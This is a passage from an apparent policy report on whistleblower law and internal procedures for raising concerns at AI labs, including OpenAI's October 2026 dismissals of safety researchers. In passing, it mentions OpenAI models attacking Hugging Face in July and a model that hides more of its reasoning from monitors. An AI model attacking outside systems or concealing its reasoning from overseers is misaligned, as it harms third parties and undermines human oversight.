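In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in support of the bill.

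### Whether federal law could undo SB 53

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that an executive order cannot block states. Congress can block them, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

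That draft has its own whistleblower protections, so staff might still have some protection. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower sections is harder to predict. They are in California's labor code, and a court might decide that they regulate employment rather than model development. But they protect reports that a lab has broken the state's transparency rules, and if Congress suspended those rules, there would be no violations to report. Section 1102.5 would probably remain in force because it applies to every industry.

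SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a defense contract might therefore override it, and staff on defense work have the fewest other people to tell.

### Limits on confidentiality agreements

Labs can bind staff to secrecy by contract as well as by policy. Grassley's office says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages people from talking to the government. That concern grew after OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects.

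Two older federal rules apply more widely. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable under trade-secret law for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The same protection covers disclosing the secret in a court filing made under seal. A lab therefore could not successfully sue a researcher for trade-secret theft for giving her results to a lawyer in confidence solely to report a suspected breach.

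The other is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. If the researcher believes the 2% figure deceived investors, her contract can't stop her from telling the SEC.

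Both rules protect a report to a particular recipient about a possible breach of the law. They leave the rest of the agreement in force, so the lab could still sue her if she posted the same results online.

### Objections to wider protection

Labs can fairly object that letting more staff report to more recipients creates more copies of a dangerous finding for attackers to steal. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting employees' reports from public-records requests and directing state officials to consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law sets no confidentiality requirements for the Attorney General's channel. The state should add them, and staff can reduce the danger by leaving out details the officials don't need.

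A lower threshold might also bring in many weak reports from people who don't understand the risks. Even the Institute for Law & AI, which wants broader protection, accepts that limiting some reports to safety staff should make them better informed. On the other side, Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. Neither argument shows how many weak reports an AI law would attract. California's yearly counts of reports may help, though they won't show how many were weak.

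An employer could still dismiss someone for poor performance after they filed a report. According to Mondaq, Pfizer won its case without a trial because it had documented years of problems with the employee's work before he reported anything.

The objection to protecting public disclosure is harder to answer. One mistaken employee can release something that nobody can take back, which is the danger the unilateralist's curse describes. The EU directive reduces this danger by normally giving an authority several months to act before the employee goes public. In an emergency, however, it lets the employee decide alone, when she has the least time to check whether she is right.

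## The labs' own procedures for raising concerns

Lab staff can report some dangers to the authorities, but many will go to their own company first. OpenAI has published its full procedure for raising concerns and Anthropic has published part of its own, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI keep most of theirs private. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these procedures for reports of misconduct and unsafe models. A researcher whose managers have blocked her paper must therefore present her complaint as a report of one or the other, much as she would under most whistleblower laws.

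### Reporting misconduct at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI, which probably includes external evaluators. Anyone covered can report misconduct, such as a breach of the law or company policy, to a manager, HR, Legal or the Compliance team. They can also use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets OpenAI reply without learning who sent them. The policy dates from January 12, and Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* still cited that version in October.

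If an engineer reports that a colleague deliberately skipped a safety test that company policy requires, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case, usually to Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team. An investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome and any discipline.

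The engineer should get an update within 30 days, by June 3, unless there are extenuating circumstances. The update doesn't have to report an outcome, and the policy sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. After some types of cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may contact the person 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

That follow-up is sensible, but it could easily come too late. The researcher in the invented dismissal case lost her job 16 days after she filed her report, before the first update would have been due. OpenAI's policy does not delay discipline against someone with an open report.

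### Raising a safety concern at OpenAI

OpenAI treats AI safety concerns separately, defining them as good-faith worries that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include breaches of its safety framework, gaps in testing and weak protection against misuse. OpenAI wants staff to raise these concerns first in ordinary discussions. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or thinks a problem needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line.

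Compliance then consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people have made the decision, or are making it, and take no further action. Otherwise it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body whose decisions OpenAI's leaders can override, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety.

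OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. The policy lists the two-day and 30-day targets only in its steps for misconduct. For a safety concern, Compliance promises to say when its review is over, and OpenAI warns that not everyone will be completely satisfied with the result. The policy provides no way to appeal.

Compliance has to establish whether the right decision-makers have "sufficient information". This check would have been useful before the Columbia accident, when managers judged the damage to the shuttle without photographs of it. It is much less useful when both sides have the same evidence and disagree about what it means. Michael Peck and his superiors at the NRC all knew about the faults near Diablo Canyon, so this check would not have resolved their dispute.

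The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports lab staff who want to raise concerns, considered the policy a clear improvement on OpenAI's three-page 2024 version. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the policy at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations and called it the most comprehensive of any leading lab's. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of executives and lawyers, or whether an employee could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court. Most American tech workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at will, and those terms may override a policy's promise. AIWI also noted that OpenAI does not commit to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

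### What the researcher could do at OpenAI

Suppose the researcher from the opening example works at OpenAI. She has two complaints: the test behind the 2% figure is unreliable, and her managers have banned her paper about it.

The unreliable test is a safety concern. If Compliance takes it seriously, her 30% result could reach a board committee even though the paper stays secret, which would help. But if the executives who approved the model's release had already seen the 30% figure, Compliance could close the matter without deciding whether they were right to rely on the test.

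The ban on publishing is harder to contest. She could call it a safety concern too, because users and officials are relying on a misleading number. Compliance would then check whether the right people had imposed the ban with enough information, and would probably find that they had, since she gave them the paper herself. Nobody would have to decide whether she could publish the two percentages without the 500 reworded requests.

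| Complaint | Route under OpenAI's policy | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The 2% test is unreliable | Safety concern | Compliance closes the matter or escalates it, possibly to a board committee |
| The ban breaks a law or company policy | Misconduct report | An investigation, normally with an update within 30 days |
| The ban is mistaken or too broad | None that leads to a ruling on the ban | More discussion with managers |
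| The paper would help attackers | Safety concern | Escalation, but no automatic delay to publication |
| Someone is about to release the paper without approval | Misconduct report | An investigation and possibly discipline |

Her colleague on the security team fears that the reworded requests would help attackers. His concern fits the policy better than hers, because OpenAI's definition of a safety concern mentions the potential for misuse. If a co-author planned to release the paper without permission, the colleague could also report that as misconduct and use the track that has deadlines. The policy therefore helps people who want a finding held back more than people who want it released.

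The researcher would take a serious risk if she sent her results to an outside safety group. OpenAI lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, along with mishandling restricted data. It does protect good-faith reports to outside authorities, such as Congress, the SEC and the California Attorney General, and she wouldn't have to tell OpenAI first. It is less clear whether the policy would protect a report to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The policy covers reports to agencies that enforce laws or have legal authority to receive reports, and the institute may not fit either description.

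### Why labs prefer informal debate

OpenAI prefers discussion mainly because it thinks people need a lot of context to judge a safety concern. This is often true. If the researcher shows her 30% result to the engineers who run the test, they might fix the problem that week, while Compliance would first have to find someone to explain the result. OpenAI also argues that many important problems are found because someone mentioned them early, and that a formal complaint is a big step over a half-formed worry.

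Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that executives also fear staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. OpenAI (2026) likewise distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and forbids the latter partly because its technology matters to US national security. This is a good reason to control what leaves the company, but not to refuse an internal review, since members of a review panel could have the same access and duty of secrecy as everyone else on the project.

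Informal debate works badly when staff must persuade the person who imposed the restriction. It may also leave no record, and it depends on people being willing to speak in front of colleagues. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study in which workers kept quiet about safety because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" is a broad category, so the study may be weak evidence about researchers at the leading labs. OpenAI's research leaders described its daily safety debates as "often spirited and highly critical" in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. But the three safety researchers it had fired warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's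 commitment to safety* (2026).

In its 2023 rules, the NRC also told engineers to try an informal conversation first. The difference is that engineers could then ask for a panel if the conversation didn't resolve their concern.

### Anthropic's procedure

In December 2025, Anthropic published its procedure for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that other misconduct fell under policies Anthropic had not published.

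In that version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. Staff could report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside company. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, and research partners could apparently use it too.

Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its framework in February and revised the reporting procedure to match. It told the Future of Life Institute that the revision adds reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option should help someone who has noticed a problem but doesn't want to accuse anyone yet.

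The institute scored a version dated March 24, 2026. It gave full marks for anonymous two-way communication, listing forbidden kinds of retaliation, and protecting the people who handle reports. It gave zero for deadlines, for appeals, and for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee. It also found no commitment to watch for retaliation during the year after a case closes.

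For the researcher, Anthropic's policy has one clear advantage over OpenAI's. On an item that includes protection for staff who report that safety results were suppressed, the institute gave Anthropic's policy 10 out of 10 and OpenAI's 2. She would probably be protected if she reported that her managers had suppressed the 30% figure. But her report would have to concern a breach of the framework, and Anthropic could reasonably find no breach even if the ban on her paper was excessive. Her report might also go to the executive who had relied on the 2% figure.

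Anthropic has promised to monitor how well the procedure works through internal and external reviews. AIWI says no other leading lab had publicly made such a promise. Six months later, the institute still gave Anthropic zero for measuring outcomes such as the number of reports, how long they take and how often retaliation follows.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's public code of conduct tells staff where to report concerns and forbids retaliation, but the detailed policies behind it are internal. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, Google DeepMind claimed stricter deadlines than any other lab: an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and a final outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, staff may escalate the case internally or to regulators and other outsiders. Google DeepMind told the institute in 2026 that nothing had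 changed.

If that is accurate, the company must answer a DeepMind scientist by a set date, a deadline that OpenAI's staff lack. But nobody outside Google can check this against the policy, and survey answers can be too generous. OpenAI, for example, answered "full" when the institute asked whether it protects disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, if internal channels fail. It added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The published text lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and mentions possible protection for disclosures to the press only in an appendix for the EU. Readers can spot this gap because OpenAI published its policy.

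Meta has a whistleblower policy, which is available to its staff and summarized in its code of conduct. It told the institute that it was also developing a procedure that would allow anonymous reports of catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. All such reports would go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Warnings would reach senior management quickly, but those two executives may well have made the decision that a warning is about.

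xAI's procedure appears to be the weakest. The company told the institute in 2025 that its legal department oversees a private policy, which explicitly covers only breaches of laws and regulations. The policy sets no deadlines and mentions none of the survey's seven kinds of retaliation, such as dismissal and demotion. The company does say staff may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The researcher's complaint about a publication ban would fall outside both the policy and this permission unless the ban broke the law.

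### How the Future of Life Institute scored the policies

The institute rates each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive, and added some about AI safety. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group scores. The institute bases its ratings on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gives zero where it has no information.

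| Company | Overall, November 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Right to appeal, July 2026 | Protection for reporting deception or suppressed safety results, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 | 10 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta's score more than doubled, but its staff may be little better off. Meta was the only large American lab that did not answer the institute's survey in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It answered in 2026, so the institute could award points for policies that may have already existed.

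The differences among the top three companies are too small to mean much. In July 2026 the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides it and the same item had earned 10 in November. There are eight items in that group and five groups, so this one zero lowered OpenAI's overall score by

10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = 0.25.

Without it, OpenAI would have scored about 5.6, level with Google. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such channel in the same policy. The policy says only that OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations, so AIWI's reading seems more accurate.

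The scores on appeals are more informative because they come closest to measuring what staff would need to challenge a restriction. In its November 2025 scores, the institute gave every company zero for appeals. It later gave Google a 5, which is puzzling because Google reported no change to its policies. The institute may have credited Google for the right to escalate a case when the decision is late, but that right doesn't help a scientist who is promptly refused.

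The institute scores companies on whether they protect someone who reports that the company suppressed a safety result. It does not score whether anyone must then reconsider the suppression, so a company could get a perfect score even if its staff had no way to contest a restriction.

### The campaign for publication, and what staff think

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories, including former lab employees and legal scholars. AIWI calls publishing the policy "Level 1" transparency. "Level 2" means also publishing how many people use the whistleblowing system and what happens to them and their reports. Transformer reported that one company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions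 about whether they would publish their policies.

The first level, publishing the policy, is worthwhile because outsiders found gaps in OpenAI's 2024 policy by reading it, and OpenAI has since closed several. AIWI's campaign may deserve only part of the credit, since OpenAI says it had begun the revision before AIWI sent its criticisms. The second level, publishing figures on how the policy is applied, would show more about how staff fare, such as whether they get an acknowledgement within a promised two days, which the policy alone can't show.

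AIWI is wary of internal channels in general, and advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites figures from the SEC, where 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. If the 75% held for all whistleblowers, those who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to appear in a retaliation case:

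(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3.

This comparison is rough, because successful whistleblowers may differ from the rest. Part of the gap also exists because a company can hardly punish someone it doesn't know has reported. The law makes reporting only to an employer riskier too. AIWI notes that under a Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not protect people from retaliation unless they have reported to the SEC.

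Nobody has yet published good figures on whether staff at the leading labs trust these channels. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with questions about what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle concerns. AIWI has promised a report but will not compare companies. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which should make them more candid but makes it harder to confirm that they work at a lab. AIWI plans to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders could answer.

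The labs could collect better figures themselves. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. To learn about restrictions in particular, a lab could also ask whether researchers had dropped or softened a paper because they expected a refusal.

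## Disputed dismissals and exit agreements at AI labs

A lab can also control what people say through exit agreements and by disciplining staff it believes have shared too much. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI. This doesn't show that OpenAI treats its staff worse than other labs do, since people who leave quietly get little press coverage.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), people who refused the clause or later criticized OpenAI could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

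A non-disparagement clause covers much more than a confidentiality agreement. If the researcher in the invented case left her lab, a confidentiality agreement would bar her from revealing her 30% result. A non-disparagement clause would also bar her from saying that the published 2% figure looked unreliable, which any outsider is free to say.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He gave up his equity so that he could criticize the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people could afford to lose that much, so we can infer little about what those who signed exit agreements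 thought from their silence.

OpenAI announced within days that it would not enforce the clause. It still had some power over former staff, because its shares were not publicly traded and holders could sell them mainly in sales the company organized. In July, Whistleblower Network News reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the SEC. Five senators also asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about agreements that might stop staff from reporting risks to regulators.

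### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
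2. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. They would let current and former staff raise such concerns with the public too, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

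The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide whether the other processes have failed. The signatories accepted one limit, that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. The EU's whistleblower directive handles the same problem with a time limit.

None of the principles would have given the researcher a ruling on her paper. The second would have allowed her to tell an independent organization about her 30% result, but that organization would have had no power to lift the restriction.

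OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met part of the second principle, but its reports stayed inside the company. As SiliconANGLE noted, the committee then consisted of Altman, three other board members and five engineering executives, so some of its members could easily have made the decisions staff wanted to complain about.

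### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner later gave his side in an interview, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. After a security incident he sent it to board members, and human resources gave him a warning. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, because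 OpenAI had announced a safety program with a four-year horizon.

He also said that OpenAI told him it had fired him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. If his account is right, the dismissal depended partly on whether one line in a document was still secret. A review panel could have answered that question quickly, before he was fired.

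In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a vice president who had opposed its plan to launch an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. A company has to act on a well-founded complaint of discrimination, even against someone who has opposed a product launch. Outsiders would need to see the complaint and the investigation to judge whether this one was well founded.

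### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. They wanted AI companies to keep models monitorable, which largely means that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes as it works. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, when METR investigated the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.

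On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff suspected that information had gone to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its inquiry, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information.

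About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1. The researchers have used interviews, a joint letter and posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) to describe what OpenAI told them.

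| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing the rules for the investigation |
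| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on October 8. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which oversee safety at the company. They denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on models that people can't monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve monitorability, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

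### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

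The company has since told NPR, in the report carried by KJZZ, that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that it did not object to Wang's access to the executive's inbox in itself, which leaves open whether it objected to what she read, how often she read it, or something else.

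OpenAI has declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. This policy is normal and can protect dismissed employees as well as the company. A detailed account of a leak may also reveal more of the secret or show an undiscovered leaker what investigators know. OpenAI had other reasons to worry about security. The Free Press Journal reported that police had recently arrested someone for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms.

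Both sides agree that Balesni and Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. OpenAI also says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers had permission for what they did, whether the researchers did anything worse, and why OpenAI dismissed them.

### Facts that would settle the dispute

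A written statement of reasons would help most, but the three say they never received one. Without it, a company can change or add to its reasons later, and the employee can't show that it has done so. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin, a podcast host, argues that the reasons given to the three looked like pretexts because they were weak and different for each person. They may have been pretexts, but three people can break different rules, and a company that suspects a leak may tell the suspects as little as possible. The investigators' report, which OpenAI has not published, would show which reasons the company had when it made the decision.

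How staff understood the rule at the time also matters. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation with METR had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no clear rule for someone whose job was to talk to an evaluator. Korbak's written instructions for that job would show whether he had been told to use only Slack, the company's messaging system. For Balesni, the key evidence is the permission he says he received to speak to Greenblatt and the draft he sent to Greenblatt.

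Evidence of how OpenAI treated other people would be harder to dismiss. Its security staff questioned others besides the three, and Korbak says that disappearing messages are standard practice in Silicon Valley. If colleagues used such messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to show what the three did that was worse. Aschenbrenner's dismissal partly supports the company, because it suggests that OpenAI has punished alleged leaks severely before. But he had just complained about security, so his case fits either explanation.

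The public timeline does little to establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. The dismissals came 30 days after The Information's article, which is consistent with a search for a leaker. They also came 19 days after Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and after a summer in which the three had argued for more openness. Dated records of when and why each of them first came under suspicion would be much more useful.

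Some of the evidence may no longer exist, including the deleted Signal messages, which might have shown whether the researchers shared secrets. Greenblatt could describe the conversations, but OpenAI suspected him too. A court could examine the records that remain, such as the mail logs and Wang's requests to the IT department. It would apply the contributing-factor test only if the law protected what the three had said or done. None of the three appears to have filed a lawsuit by early December.

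### How a dispute over sharing becomes a disciplinary case

OpenAI's staff had disagreed for months about how much METR should see. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Each had a reasonable point, and a panel could have decided which categories of information METR needed. OpenAI instead settled the scope of access through management and negotiation with METR.

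Once OpenAI suspects an employee of sharing too much, it treats the disagreement over a restriction as possible misconduct. Investigators ask whether the employee had permission, not whether the restriction was sensible. The company wrote the restriction, decides whether a message broke it, and chooses the penalty. Its policy on raising concerns offers no appeal. An employee can argue that the information was harmless or already public, as Aschenbrenner did, but has to make that argument to the people accusing him.

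The letter went to the oversight bodies because they were responsible for safety at OpenAI, but they were an awkward choice for a dispute over three dismissals. The public reply came from the research leaders, and OpenAI has not said that any of the oversight bodies examined the cases.

Anthropic's rule for its arrangement with METR would prevent some of these disputes. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic's staff should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). An employee with that list knows roughly what they can't share. The rule might not have protected Balesni, though, because he was discussing architectures with Greenblatt. Someone would still have had to judge whether his draft revealed a particular design or only argued against a type of design.

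### Questions from Congress

On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by November 13, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to respond.

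The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the July incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The two employees had used the informal route that OpenAI recommends, and the people responsible for the schedule judged their warning.

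California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal internal documents about safety, but it is unlikely to reveal why three people lost their jobs.

### New rules for talking to outside assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Staff from these organizations will work inside OpenAI for limited periods, so the company has had to write rules about who may talk to them.

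Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would stop a careless employee from giving away a secret, but also stop the researcher in the invented case from quietly showing an assessor her 30% result, unless her managers had already put her on the list of employees the assessors may speak to.

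The terms on what Apollo may publish are more encouraging. As quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. OpenAI's earlier published terms contained no such limit.

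Terms elsewhere are less generous. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's Slack, and thinks only two can really talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also said that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

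All three dismissed researchers say the program falls short of Altman's promise. Balesni said that in his last week he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating small improvements to auditors' access when Altman had already promised much more. The program does meet part of the letter's request for clear rules, because an employee on the list now knows that the conversation is allowed but may not know which subjects they can discuss.

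### Whether staff are now afraid to speak

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are well placed to hear of such fears, but they are describing the fears of unnamed people and are in dispute with OpenAI. OpenAI says that staff debate safety every day. This claim is equally hard to check, and frightened staff would probably say less in those debates.

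The complaint predates the October dismissals. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate. His account supports the view that the problem at OpenAI is a lasting one, though he too had left the company by then. It also makes it harder to blame those dismissals for all of the fear that staff may feel now.

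Some evidence suggests that staff were willing to speak up before the dismissals. The letter says 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition for slower AI development in the summer of 2026. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would be a warning sign, although people might have changed their minds about the subject. OpenAI could learn more from its own records by comparing how many concerns staff raised, and how many staff agreed to speak to assessors when asked, before and after October 1.

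Even so, some fear seems likely, because the dismissals were public and the exact reasons were not. Suppose an employee thinks that each conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal for a breach she can't foresee. If she has ten such conversations a year and the risks are independent, her chance of losing her job is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

A colleague who doesn't know what the three dismissed OpenAI researchers did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. She would sensibly have fewer conversations, even if the true risk were close to zero. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers. OpenAI could reduce the fear by describing the kind of conduct it punished, without naming who did what or revealing the information involved.

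## Designing a challenge procedure for an AI lab

An employee who is unsure what she may share would take fewer risks if she could get a ruling from someone other than her manager. No leading AI lab has published a procedure for getting such a ruling. Researchers have proposed most of the parts of one, though usually for another purpose.

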